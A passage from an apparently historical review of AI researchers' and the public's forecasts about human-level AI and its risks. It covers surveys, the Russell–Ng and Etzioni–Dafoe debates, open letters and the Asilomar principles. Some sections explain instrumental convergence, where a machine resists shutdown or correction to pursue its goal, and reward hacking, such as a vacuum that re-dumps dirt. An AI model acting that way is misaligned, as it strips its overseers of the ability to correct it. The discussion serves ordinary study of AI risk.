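The survey does not establish why. One plausible reason is that "task" lets people think about AI in general, while "occupation" makes them think of particular jobs and the awkward things those jobs involve. Answers about individual occupations fit this explanation. Respondents expected machines to take over the job of an AI researcher in about 80 to 124 years, depending on where they had studied, even though they expected HLMI, which by definition could do that job, in 45 years. Some people may also have been thinking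 about when employers would adopt the machines, although the question was only about whether somebody could build them.

People who named years for given probabilities expected HLMI sooner than those who gave probabilities for fixed dates. When Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2019, the group that named years gave timelines 57% shorter (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). No research showed which format was more accurate, so Grace and colleagues averaged the two.

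### Asia and North America

Respondents with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. For China and the United States alone, the figures were 28 and 76 years. Both regional groups expected machines to master truck driving in a little over ten years, so they disagreed mostly about more distant events. Years in the field and number of citations made no measurable difference to the forecasts.

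Zhang and colleagues found a similar regional gap three years later. The researchers surveyed all published at the same conferences and could read the same papers, yet the country where they had studied mattered more to their forecasts than their experience did. This suggests that they did not base their forecasts mainly on technical evidence.

### A real problem, but not yet

Grace and colleagues also asked researchers to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects of HLMI on humanity. The median answers were 20% for extremely good, 25% for good, 20% for neutral, 10% for bad and 5% for extremely bad, for which the survey gave human extinction as an example. At least half of those who answered therefore gave a probability of 5% or more to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

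Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given an existential catastrophe a mean probability of 18%, but a few very high answers can pull up a mean, so the two results do not show that worry declined. The answers also varied by group, from 6% among members of the Greek AI association and 8% among the most-cited authors to 24% among people from the general AI conferences. Similar worries date back at least to the early 1970s, when, in a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists that Müller and Bostrom mention, about half of those who answered called the risk of a machine takeover negligible and most of the others called it substantial.

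Few researchers in 2016 expected a sudden leap. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would become vastly better than people at everything within two years of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Half thought it unlikely that the argument for an intelligence explosion was broadly correct.

The survey included a passage in which Stuart Russell, one of the Berkeley researchers who worked on the off-switch game, argued that a highly capable machine with a badly specified goal could do great harm. Of those who answered, 70% called this at least a moderately important problem (31% moderately important, 34% important and 5% among the most important in the field). But 63% said that working on it now was less valuable than working on other problems in the field, including 22% who said it was much less valuable. Only about 8% thought it was more valuable.

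These answers are consistent if most respondents thought the problem was real but distant. Someone who expects HLMI in 2061 can reasonably leave the work to later researchers, who will know what the machines look like. The survey did not ask for reasons, so other explanations are possible. A third of respondents thought the problem was harder than other problems in the field, and some may have doubted that anyone could make progress on it.

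Respondents were more favourable to safety research in general, which the survey described as work to minimise the risks of AI. Forty-eight per cent wanted society to give it higher priority, and 12% wanted lower. Researchers could sound alarmed or indifferent depending on whether someone quoted only the 70% or only the 63%.

### The milestones, scored

Most of the dates forecast for HLMI are still in the future, so no one can check them yet. The 2016 survey's forecasts for 32 specific milestones are more useful for judging accuracy. Between 24 and 52 researchers considered each milestone, and they expected 20 of the 32 within ten years, by the summer of 2026. Some of the 2016 forecasts were too early and others too late. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI, compared more recent forecasts with what happened.

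| Milestone | Forecast in 2016 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | About 2020 | On time: the program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker in 2019 |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop assistant | About 2022 | Forecast too early: in 2022 researchers announced a robot speed record of 30 to 40 garments an hour |
| Assemble any LEGO set from its instructions | About 2024 | Forecast too early: general-purpose robots could not do it by then |
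| Write a high-school history essay that earns high marks | About 2026 | Three years ahead: in 2023 GPT-4 got the top grade in a US history examination that includes essays |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | About 2050 | 25 years ahead: in 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best human score was 90 |
| Routinely prove theorems that top journals would publish | About 2059 | More than 30 years ahead for the proofs: by October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, according to Todd |

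The full wording of the last milestone also required machines to think of the theorems themselves, so solving open problems that mathematicians have already stated does not meet that requirement. But the proofs were the part that most people expected to take until the middle of the century.

Researchers also got the order wrong. They expected robots to fold laundry about 28 years before a program could match the best Putnam entrants. But programs mastered the examination first, and in the year forecast for laundry folding, shop assistants could still fold faster than any robot. An adviser who used the survey to decide which professions AI would disrupt soonest would have focused on clothing shops rather than mathematics departments.

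Long after 2016, researchers still expected AI's progress in mathematics to take longer than it did. VentureBeat reported that researchers surveyed in 2023 expected AI to take 22 years to prove publishable theorems and 27 to solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. According to Todd, more than 1,000 researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for solving such a problem. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the seven, on the equations of fluid flow. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

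Other abilities remain oddly weak. Stanford's 2026 AI Index found that models beat human baselines in competition mathematics, but a leading model read analogue clocks correctly only about half the time (The Decoder, 2026).

### How the dates moved

Forecasts for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between 2016 and 2022. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported that they moved sharply in 2023, after ChatGPT.

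| Survey date | People | What had to happen | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than workers | 2061 |
| 2019 | 296 | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, better than the median person paid to do them | 2060 |
| 2022 | 738 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Same as 2016 | 2047 |
| April–May 2026 | A panel of experts and practised forecasters | 90% of non-physical tasks, better than the top tenth of experts and at no more than five times the cost | 2050 |

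Zhang and colleagues also resurveyed people who had answered in 2016. The 49 whose replies they could match had given a combined date of 2062 for human-level AI, and three years later they gave 2076. The sample was too small to show a real change, but there was no sign that these researchers had come to expect human-level AI sooner between AlphaGo and GPT-2.

The two wordings still produced different forecasts in 2023. The forecast date for automating all occupations had moved from 2164 to 2116 in a year, but it was still 69 years later than the date for HLMI. Researchers in 2023 also gave a 10% chance that machines would do every task better than people by 2027.

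The 2026 figure comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records at predicting world events. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) compared the panel's date with that of the investor Nathan Benaich, whose annual report predicted general AI in 2027 without defining it. The panel's median of 2050 is slightly later than the researchers' date of 2047, even though the panel's definition leaves out physical work. The panel members and the researchers are different people, so this does not show that anyone came to expect general AI later. *'I was seriously wrong'* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that some other experts thought superintelligence might arrive as soon as the following year.

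Researchers' median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, by contrast, showed no steady trend. It was 5% in 2016, 2% in 2019 and 5% again in 2022, according to Zhang and colleagues and AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022). AI Impacts reported that in 2023 the median was still at least 5%, and that between a third and a half of respondents put the chance at 10% or more. From 2016 to 2023, the share who wanted society to give safety research higher priority rose from 48% to about 70%. This fits the idea that many researchers in 2016 thought the problem was real but distant, because they came to want action without becoming much more pessimistic about the outcome.

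Some researchers have since called for action beyond research. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support international work on tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development.

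### How far to trust the answers

Almost four in five of the people Grace and colleagues contacted did not reply. To limit the resulting bias, the researchers left the subject out of the invitation, kept the questionnaire to about 12 minutes, and offered payment. They also compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents and called the differences small, but the non-respondents averaged 4,528 citations and 11.1 years in the field, compared with 2,741 citations and 8.6 years for respondents. Neither characteristic predicted a person's date for HLMI, so these differences probably did little to bias the timelines.

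Differences of opinion between respondents and non-respondents are harder to check. A reader who commented on Katja Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) suspected that researchers who see no danger in AI are less likely to open such a survey, which would make the published levels of concern too high. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that the forecast dates would be too early if researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential are overrepresented, as they may be.

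If 70% of respondents called Russell's problem at least moderately important, the true figure among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 15%, if all the nonrespondents disagreed, to about 94%, if they all agreed. Neither extreme is at all likely, but the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that researchers who didn't respond hold similar views to those who did.

Questions about tiny probabilities are especially sensitive to wording. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) cites an earlier survey by the institute in which a change of wording altered people's estimates of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000. In 2023, AI researchers gave more consistent answers to the four questions about extreme outcomes, but a person with no firm view can write "5%" each time to mean "unlikely, but I can't rule it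 out". The 5% figure is reasonable evidence that many researchers took the risk of extinction seriously, but poor evidence that the chance is 5% rather than 1% or 20%.

Building AI is also a different skill from predicting its progress. In 2012–13, when Müller and Bostrom asked which approaches would contribute most to HLMI, 48% of respondents chose cognitive science. Only 40% chose neural networks, 37% faster hardware and 36% large datasets, the combination behind almost all the progress that followed. In the 2016 survey, a third of respondents said they had thought little or very little about when HLMI would arrive. Grace and colleagues cited a long study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which political experts predicted events less well than crude extrapolation from statistics, but hoped AI would be easier to predict because progress in many technologies has been fairly regular over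 long periods.

More recent evidence suggests that expertise helps a little. Todd found that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most over the 18 months to October 2026. AI experts underestimated it less, and only company leaders overestimated it, by a small amount. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert in its survey expected the best AI to score 14% on a difficult programming test in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of the test's problems soon after the survey closed.

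Epoch AI, which tracks trends in the field, examined a survey about progress in 2025 and found that the median forecast was close to correct on most of the tests related to AI research. Half of the respondents expected HLMI by 2030, far sooner than the researchers in the large surveys did. They may have understood the technology better, but people who always expect rapid progress would also have done well in 2025, when progress was rapid.

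## Why did experts disagree in public about long-term danger?

Most researchers who answered the 2016 survey thought that a highly capable machine with a badly chosen goal was a problem of some importance, though few wanted to work on it yet. Experts disagreed much more sharply in public. Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, warned that nobody knew how to control the machines the field was trying to build. Andrew Ng, chief scientist of the Chinese internet company Baidu, said that worrying about this was like worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Both agreed that the AI of the day posed no such threat, but they disagreed about whether to start work on a danger when nobody could predict its arrival.

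### The case for concern

Nick Bostrom made the case at length in *Superintelligence* (2014), but its core had already appeared in an earlier paper. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argued that intelligence, meaning skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends, does not determine goals. That skill can serve almost any goal, so a brilliant machine could aim only to count grains of sand or make paperclips. Bostrom called this the orthogonality thesis because intelligence and goals are like two axes of a graph, where the position on one does not determine the position on the other.

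Bostrom argued that a machine could plan superbly without realising its goal was wrong. Even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully understands them, the machine could plan well without understanding them. But the thesis only concerns which minds are possible, not how likely engineers are to build one with a harmful goal.

Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016), in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, explained how machines might cause harm by accident. They gave the example of a robot vacuum cleaner told to clean up as much dirt as possible. If it can empty its container onto the floor, it will keep dumping the same dirt and collecting it again. Its designer should have asked for a clean floor. Engineers can sometimes prove that a program meets its written goal, but they cannot prove that the goal is what people want, because that has no formal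 definition. The difficulty grows with the range of things a machine does. Nobody could turn even a country's laws into a formula, and those laws work only because people interpret them sensibly.

In a 2014 comment on the website Edge, Russell pointed out that if a goal depends on only some of the things a machine can change, the machine will often push the others to extremes. Suppose a machine divides 100 units of electricity between a paperclip factory and a town, and each unit makes ten paperclips. If the factory gets x units, the machine's score is 10x, which is highest when x is 100 and the town gets nothing. The formula leaves out the town, so this can happen even if the machine has no hostility toward it.

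People would normally notice and correct the mistake. Bostrom argued that many goals give a machine a reason to prevent that, a claim known as instrumental convergence. A machine built to make paperclips would make none if it were switched off or given a different goal. Staying on, keeping its goal and acquiring more resources would help it make paperclips, and would help with most other goals too. Bostrom allowed for exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust its promises. Russell's off-switch game provided another, since a machine that is unsure of its goal can do better by letting people correct it.

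The case for working on long-term risk did not depend on general AI arriving soon. Luke Muehlhauser ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studied such risk. In *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (2014), he wrote that he and Nick Bostrom expected human-level AI later than AI scientists typically did. He still wanted to start early because a solution might take decades.

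Russell and colleagues added that the chance of building such machines only had to be "non-negligible" to justify research, just as people insure their homes without expecting a fire. They recalled that in 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction. That story is a good reason to distrust confident claims that something will never happen, but forecasters have also predicted many inventions that didn't arrive. Insurers also know how often houses burn down, while AI researchers don't know the odds of building such machines. The argument best supports modest spending on research, which is all that Russell and colleagues used it for.

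### The sceptics' case

In Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng said that dangerous AI might exist in hundreds or thousands of years but that there was no productive way to work on it now. In a Quora answer that HuffPost reprinted, he gave a technical reason for thinking it was far off. Almost all the economic value of deep learning came from training on labelled examples, he wrote, and labelled data were scarce. Everyone hoped for a breakthrough in learning without labels, but nobody could predict when it would come.

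But if nobody could predict it, nobody could be sure it was far away. GPT-1 and BERT, the language models of 2018, learned mostly from unlabelled text. Ng's claim about productive work was also soon out of date, because in 2016 researchers published experiments on reward hacking and proofs about interruption. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell answered the Mars comparison by suggesting a better one, a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

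The psychologist Steven Pinker objected that people who feared AI were projecting the psychology of domineering men onto machines. In a passage that Shermer (2017) quotes, he argued that intelligence could equally develop "with no desire to annihilate innocents or dominate the civilization". Bostrom agreed that intelligence brings no such desire, and warned against imagining machines with human passions. Pinker's objection refutes the film version of the danger, in which robots come to hate their makers, but it does not address the argument that a machine might resist correction because correction would interfere with its task.

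Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, gave a better reply to that argument by distinguishing intelligence from autonomy. A program can answer hard questions without pursuing goals of its own. In an online discussion of Etzioni's essay, one reader observed that people worried about AI had not yet shown with much rigour that the two were inseparable. Bostrom's reasoning applies to agents with goals that extend into the future, but it does not establish whether developers would build such agents. Developers had a commercial reason to build them, because an assistant that can carry out a task is worth more than one that only advises.

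Many sceptics worried most about the effects of the alarm itself. Ng thought that fear of "evil killer AI" was already leading policymakers to spend resources on an imaginary problem, though Ng's answer gave no example. The Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017) reported Ng's complaint that the hype helped to hide the jobs AI would destroy. In Edge's *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in superintelligence to a religion. Lanier also argued that if people credit "the AI" with a translation, they forget the human translators whose work the program learned from, and the owners of the biggest computers keep the money.

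### The Stanford report

The most official statement of the sceptical view came in September 2016, in the first report of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100), a Stanford project meant to assess the field every five years for a century. Its 17-member panel, which included Etzioni, saw no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind. AI100's *2016 Overview (Annotated)* (2016) went further, stating that a race of superhuman robots was not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

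Russell accepted the finding about imminent threats, but told MIT Technology Review that it did not rule out long-term risk (*Artificial intelligence wants to be your bro, not your foe*, 2016). The physicist Max Tegmark called the remark about impossibility controversial and said some AI researchers found it too pessimistic. Russell later returned to the remark in *Human Compatible*, in a passage that *Book Review* (2020) quotes, and expressed surprise that AI researchers were now claiming their own field could not succeed.

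The panel had not studied the question in any depth. Grosz and Stone (2018) explained in *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence and Its Impact on Society* that it had concentrated on specialised technologies already affecting cities, because general AI was much further off. But Russell and colleagues pointed out that AI100's founders had listed loss of control as a subject for the project. A policymaker could easily have thought the report rebutted the arguments, when it had not discussed them.

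### Etzioni against Dafoe and Russell

Three weeks after the report came out, Etzioni published an article in MIT Technology Review headlined "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity". Its evidence was Etzioni's own survey, in which most respondents had put superintelligence more than 25 years away, a period Etzioni called "beyond the foreseeable horizon".

Allan Dafoe, a political scientist at Yale, and Russell replied in the same magazine with *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Their main objection was that the survey had asked when superintelligence would arrive, not whether it would be dangerous. Russell, one of the experts best known for worrying about the risk, had himself answered "more than 25 years", and Etzioni had counted that answer as evidence that experts weren't worried. They added that the same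 figures would have supported a headline saying that 75% of experts thought superintelligence was inevitable.

They also rejected the complaint that pessimists ignore the benefits of AI, writing that nuclear engineers who study meltdowns are not ignoring cheap electricity. They cited Bostrom's survey of leading researchers, more than half of whom gave at least a 15% chance that human-level AI would turn out badly. That was the right question to ask, but only 29 people in that group answered it.

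Etzioni's response, dated 2 November, was conciliatory. He apologised for quoting an anonymous researcher who had likened Bostrom to Donald Trump, and agreed that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. He defended the survey as unique data, but did not answer the objection that it had asked about something else. Dafoe and Russell were right on the narrow dispute. The larger one remained unresolved, since neither article examined whether developers could avoid building machines that resist correction.

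### Puerto Rico and the open letter

Etzioni and Russell had signed the same open letter the year before. On 2–4 January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new American non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, brought together AI researchers, economists and lawyers in Puerto Rico. According to CRASSH, a Cambridge centre, the institute organised the private meeting with another Cambridge research centre, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, paid for it. The letter followed, and on 11 January it had the support of over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers, according to CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). More than 8,000 people eventually signed, including Bostrom, Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Yann LeCun, the head of Facebook's AI laboratory. At about the same time, LeCun dismissed some distant fears as material for science fiction.

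They could all sign because the letter asked for so little. In Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), signatories agreed that:

- AI was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more.
- Its potential benefits were huge, and research should help to gain them while avoiding "potential pitfalls".
- Researchers should expand work on making AI robust and beneficial, so that systems "must do what we want them to do".
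- Some of that research could begin immediately.

The letter did not mention extinction or superintelligence, or ask for a law or a pause. An attached paper by Russell, Dewey and Tegmark gave examples of research. Its short-term half covered jobs, liability for self-driving cars, autonomous weapons and privacy, and its long-term half included machines that avoid being switched off. Signatories endorsed these as useful research topics without committing to any view of how likely the dangers were.

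Four days after the letter came out, Musk gave $10 million for grants to carry out the research it proposed, according to Stop Killer Robots, a campaign against autonomous weapons. In July the institute awarded about $7 million to 37 projects, on subjects ranging from how machines might learn human values to how people could keep control of weapons.

Alexander (2015) argued in *AI Researchers On AI Risk* that the public dispute exaggerated the practical disagreement, since both sides wanted a few capable people to begin work and neither wanted to ban AI research. Ng's comment to Fortune (2016) fitted that description. He did not mind if others set up committees on the subject, but he had no wish to join one.

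The same overlap appeared when the White House asked for comments on AI in 2016. MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* reproduces many of the replies. The main American AI association wrote that most researchers were sceptical about superintelligence, but it also called for urgent research to make AI safer. Bostrom's institute recommended four topics, including reward hacking and scalable oversight, and X, Google's research laboratory for ambitious projects, endorsed a list of problems that included those two. Anyone funding technical research could therefore have satisfied both camps. The US Chamber of Commerce, a lobbying group, was less careful with the argument. It told the White House that fear of rogue AI rested on the idea that machines could become conscious, but Bostrom and Russell did not rely on that idea.

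### OpenAI in public and in private

Musk also helped to found OpenAI, a non-profit laboratory that launched in December 2015 with $1 billion in pledges. He chaired it with Sam Altman, a technology investor. In its announcement, OpenAI said that human-level AI could do great good and great harm, and that it was hard to predict when such AI would come within reach. OpenAI promised to share any patents with the world and to encourage its researchers to publish.

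In emails that became public in 2024 during Musk's legal dispute with the company, the founders described the danger to each other as they did in public. Altman had already written in a blog post that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival. In May 2015 he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, so it would be good if somebody other than Google did it first. He also said the new laboratory would support all regulation.

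The private messages differed from the announcement on openness and timing. In January 2016, weeks after the launch, OpenAI's research director, Ilya Sutskever, wrote to colleagues that the laboratory should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that sharing everything was useful for now, partly because it helped with recruitment. Musk agreed. In the summer of 2017, OpenAI's leaders told Musk that in as little as four years, an overnight experiment might use enough computing power to produce general AI if they had the right algorithm. They expected to take a few more years to find that algorithm.

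That was far earlier than 2061, the estimate from the researchers' survey, or the "decades" that the White House had reported. But the message was partly a request for money, and Musk was the main donor, so its writers had a reason to be optimistic. It also predicted that robotics would be completely solved within three years, which did not happen. The emails are good evidence that one leading laboratory was planning for general AI within a decade while officials heard that it was distant. They do not show what researchers elsewhere privately believed.

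### The Asilomar principles

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a second meeting, at Asilomar in California. According to *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024), 140 people, mostly molecular biologists, met there in 1975 to discuss the dangers of genetic engineering. The next year, the US National Institutes of Health turned their safety recommendations into guidelines for the research it funded.

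About 150 people, including Musk and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, attended the 2017 Asilomar meeting, according to IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute. The organisers had drafted principles from existing reports. Participants revised them in small groups, and everyone then voted on each version. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) reports that each of the 23 final principles had the support of at least 90% of participants.

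| Group | Number | What signatories endorsed, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Research | 5 | Funding for research on beneficial use; cooperation between developers so that they do not cut corners on safety |
| Ethics and values | 13 | The ability to find out why an AI system caused harm; explanations that a competent person can audit when AI helps decide court cases; no arms race in lethal autonomous weapons |
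| Longer-term issues | 5 | No strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI; strict controls on systems that improve or copy themselves; superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity |

Unlike the 2015 letter, Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) mentioned superintelligence and existential risk by name. But people with very different beliefs could sign it. One principle required efforts against catastrophic risks to be "commensurate with their expected impact". Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at one in five and someone who puts it at one in a thousand can both accept that, although the first would have grounds to spend 200 times as much. No principle named anyone to check compliance. Lawyers call such texts soft law because nobody can enforce them in court, though California's legislature later endorsed these principles.

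Some of the criticism came from AI researchers. Dan Weld, a signatory from the University of Washington, agreed that nobody should assume an upper limit on AI, but disliked the hint that superhuman machines were close, because it distracted from job losses and terrorism. Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency*, objected that the principles required transparency only after harm and in court decisions. Blue and Hogan later criticised the process because participation was by invitation and the people who built the technology decided which of its problems counted. Their description was fair, and it helps to explain why the principles gave legislators so little to enact.

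### Present harms and future ones

Weld's complaint reflected a wider split between researchers who studied long-term risk and those who studied the harm AI was already doing. In June 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, argued in The New York Times that fear of superintelligence diverted attention from biased systems such as COMPAS. Crawford wrote that the affluent men who dominated the debate might see a future machine as the greatest threat, but that people who already faced discrimination were being harmed now. The two groups tended to want different things from a legislature, such as research on off switches for a superintelligence or audits of bail software, and neither measure would address the other group's concern.

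Both sides could take deliberate misuse seriously. In February 2018, 26 researchers from institutions including Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. Several worked at institutes founded to study threats to humanity's survival, yet the report, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin, covered only about the next five years and left superintelligence aside. It argued that AI would make existing attacks cheaper and more common, enable new ones, and make attacks more precise and harder to trace. In one invented scenario, a cleaning robot carrying a bomb joins the ordinary robots at a finance ministry, cleans alongside them, and explodes when it recognises the minister's face.

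Brundage, Avin and their colleagues wanted policymakers to work closely with technical researchers, and researchers to consider misuse before publishing. They suggested borrowing from computer security, where people who find a flaw often tell the manufacturer before the public. This advice suited both camps, because checking research before release would protect against fraud in 2018 and might matter more as systems improved. But the report excluded mass unemployment and other harms that nobody intended, so it didn't cover most of what worried Crawford and Ng. A year later, OpenAI cited the danger of malicious use when it withheld the full version of GPT-2.

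## What did the public know, and who told them?

Most people who came across the experts' dispute did so through newspapers or television. Four large surveys between early 2016 and mid-2018 recorded what the public knew about AI and what people wanted done about it. The polling company Ipsos MORI conducted interviews for the Royal Society, Britain's academy of science, and reported them in *Public views of Machine Learning* (2017). The European Commission's *Attitudes towards the impact of digitisation and automation on daily life* (Special Eurobarometer 460, 2017) covered the whole European Union. The Pew Research Center's *Automation in Everyday Life* surveyed Americans in 2017, and Zhang and Dafoe's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) surveyed them in 2018. Dafoe was the political scientist who, with Russell, had replied to Etzioni.

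| Survey | Fieldwork | Sample | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ipsos MORI | January–February 2016 | 978 people aged 15 and over in Great Britain, face to face | "Machine learning" and eight uses of it |
| European Commission | March 2017 | Nearly 30,000 people in 28 countries, face to face | "Robots and artificial intelligence", among other digital technologies |
| Pew Research Center | May 2017 | 4,135 American adults | Driverless vehicles, robot carers, hiring software and machines that do many human jobs |
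| Zhang and Dafoe | June 2018 | 2,000 American adults, online | AI, its governance and high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) |

### Familiar products, unfamiliar method

Only 9% of the British sample had heard the term "machine learning", and 3% felt they knew at least a fair amount about it. But 89% had heard of at least one of the eight uses that Ipsos MORI described. Computers that recognise speech (76%) and driverless vehicles (75%) were the best known, and computers that invest in the stock market (30%) were the least known. The 9% figure therefore measures recognition of a technical term more than awareness of the technology.

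The phrase "artificial intelligence" was more familiar. But *General attitudes toward AI*, a chapter of Zhang and Dafoe's study from the Center for the Governance of AI, cites a 2017 poll in which nearly half of Americans said they were unfamiliar with AI. In the Eurobarometer, fewer than half of Europeans had heard, read or seen anything about AI in the previous year.

Zhang and Dafoe also tested whether people could recognise AI. They gave each person one of four terms without defining it, and asked which of ten products used it. All ten used AI or machine learning. Among those given "artificial intelligence", 64% picked social robots, 63% virtual assistants and 56% driverless cars. Fewer than half picked Google Search, Google Translate, Facebook's photo tagging or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon.

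People tended to recognize AI in machines that talk or move, but to miss it in software that sorts, ranks or recommends, such as the systems that courts and lenders were using. Some of the wrong answers came from carelessness, since only 68% of respondents asked about "robotics" picked industrial robots.

### Hopes and worries

British opinion on machine learning was evenly divided. Ipsos MORI found that 29% of people thought its benefits outweighed its risks, 29% thought the opposite, and 36% thought the two were equal. In an earlier survey, 55% had said the benefits of science in general outweighed the risks.

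Views depended heavily on the use. The most popular of the eight uses was facial recognition to catch criminals, for which 61% saw more benefit than risk and 15% saw more risk than benefit. Only 27% saw more benefit than risk in driverless vehicles, and 22% in military robots that make their own decisions. The description of facial recognition mentioned catching criminals but gave no error rates, and the Gender Shades study was not published until two years later.

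Europeans were more positive on the whole. According to Innovators Magazine's *Robots prove popular with Europeans*, 68% considered robots and AI good for society. But about 74% expected them to destroy more jobs than they created, so many people must have held both opinions.

Jobs dominated the American answers too. When Pew Research Center described a future in which robots and computers do many human jobs, 72% were worried and 33% were enthusiastic (people could be both), and 76% expected inequality to become much worse. Although 77% found this future realistic, only 30% of workers thought machines were likely to take over most of their own job in their lifetime. Six per cent said they had already lost a job, pay or hours because of automation.

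Zhang and Dafoe gave people a definition of AI with five examples, such as translation or diagnosing disease, and got a milder response. Of the respondents, 41% supported developing AI, 22% opposed it and 28% did neither. In another poll from the period, 77% of Americans expected AI to have a mostly or very positive effect on life and work over the next ten years. An official could have cited one of these polls to show that Americans feared AI and another to show that they welcomed it. The results differed because one pollster had described mass automation and the others had described a general technology.

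### Human-level AI by 2026

Zhang and Dafoe defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as machines that do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median person. The median respondent gave it a 54% chance of arriving by 2028, 70% by 2038 and 88% by 2068. Zhang and Dafoe then combined the public's answers with the method that Grace and colleagues had used for AI researchers, and got a 50% chance by 2026. For the AI researchers, Grace and colleagues had got a 50% chance by 2061.

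The two definitions differ, because Grace and colleagues required machines to beat human workers at every task. But that probably can't explain a gap of 35 years, since Walsh found a gap of 22 years between newspaper readers and experts who answered an identical question. People with computing or engineering degrees were only slightly more cautious than the rest of Zhang and Dafoe's sample, giving HLMI a 50% chance by 2028.

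The percentages are less exact than they look. The researchers replaced every "don't know" with the average answer, which for 2028 was also 54%. Respondents also gave high probabilities to almost any dramatic event. Zhang and Dafoe asked them to judge 15 global risks, each of which would seriously harm at least a tenth of humanity, and the average answers implied that about eight would happen within ten years. Taking the public's HLMI forecast literally would require a reason to trust it more than the forecast of eight global disasters.

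Harm from AI ranked near the bottom of the survey's list of risks. On average, respondents put its chance at about 44%, which was low for this survey, and they rated it lower in both likelihood and impact than cyber attacks or extreme weather. Nearly 1,000 experts surveyed by the World Economic Forum had also ranked harm from new technology low, but their question combined AI with geoengineering and synthetic biology. The public and these experts may have agreed, but the questions are too different to prove it.

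When asked about the long-run effect of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) on humanity, 34% of Americans expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an option that mentioned human extinction. Another 26% expected the effect to be good, and 18% didn't know. AI researchers had, on average, given an extremely bad outcome a 9% probability.

The 12% and the 9% are not directly comparable because members of the public each picked one outcome, while the researchers divided 100% among five. If every American had believed the chance of extinction was 12% and then picked the most likely outcome, nobody would have picked extinction. The safe comparison is that the researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, while more of the public expected harm than benefit.

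Among the public, these worries were not concentrated among affluent men. In the survey, 39% of men supported developing HLMI, compared with 25% of women. Support was 47% among people in households earning over $100,000 and 24% among those in households earning under $30,000. Kate Crawford had suggested that such worries belonged mainly to affluent men, but she was writing about the prominent commentators who led the debate, so these results do not contradict her.

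### What "careful management" meant

The Eurobarometer interviewers read Europeans the statement "Robots and artificial intelligence are technologies that require careful management." Of those questioned, 88% agreed and 7% disagreed. Zhang and Dafoe repeated the question in the United States, where 82% agreed and 6% disagreed. They randomly varied the wording between "AI", "robots" and "AI and robots", which made no measurable difference.

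Europeans had been giving this answer for years. Robohub's *Study shows public perception of robotics generally positive in EU but declining* reports that 91% wanted careful management of robots in 2012 and 89% in 2014. In 2012, Bostrom had not yet published *Superintelligence*, and AlphaGo was four years away. News about AI therefore cannot have created the demand for careful management, which didn't grow as the news spread.

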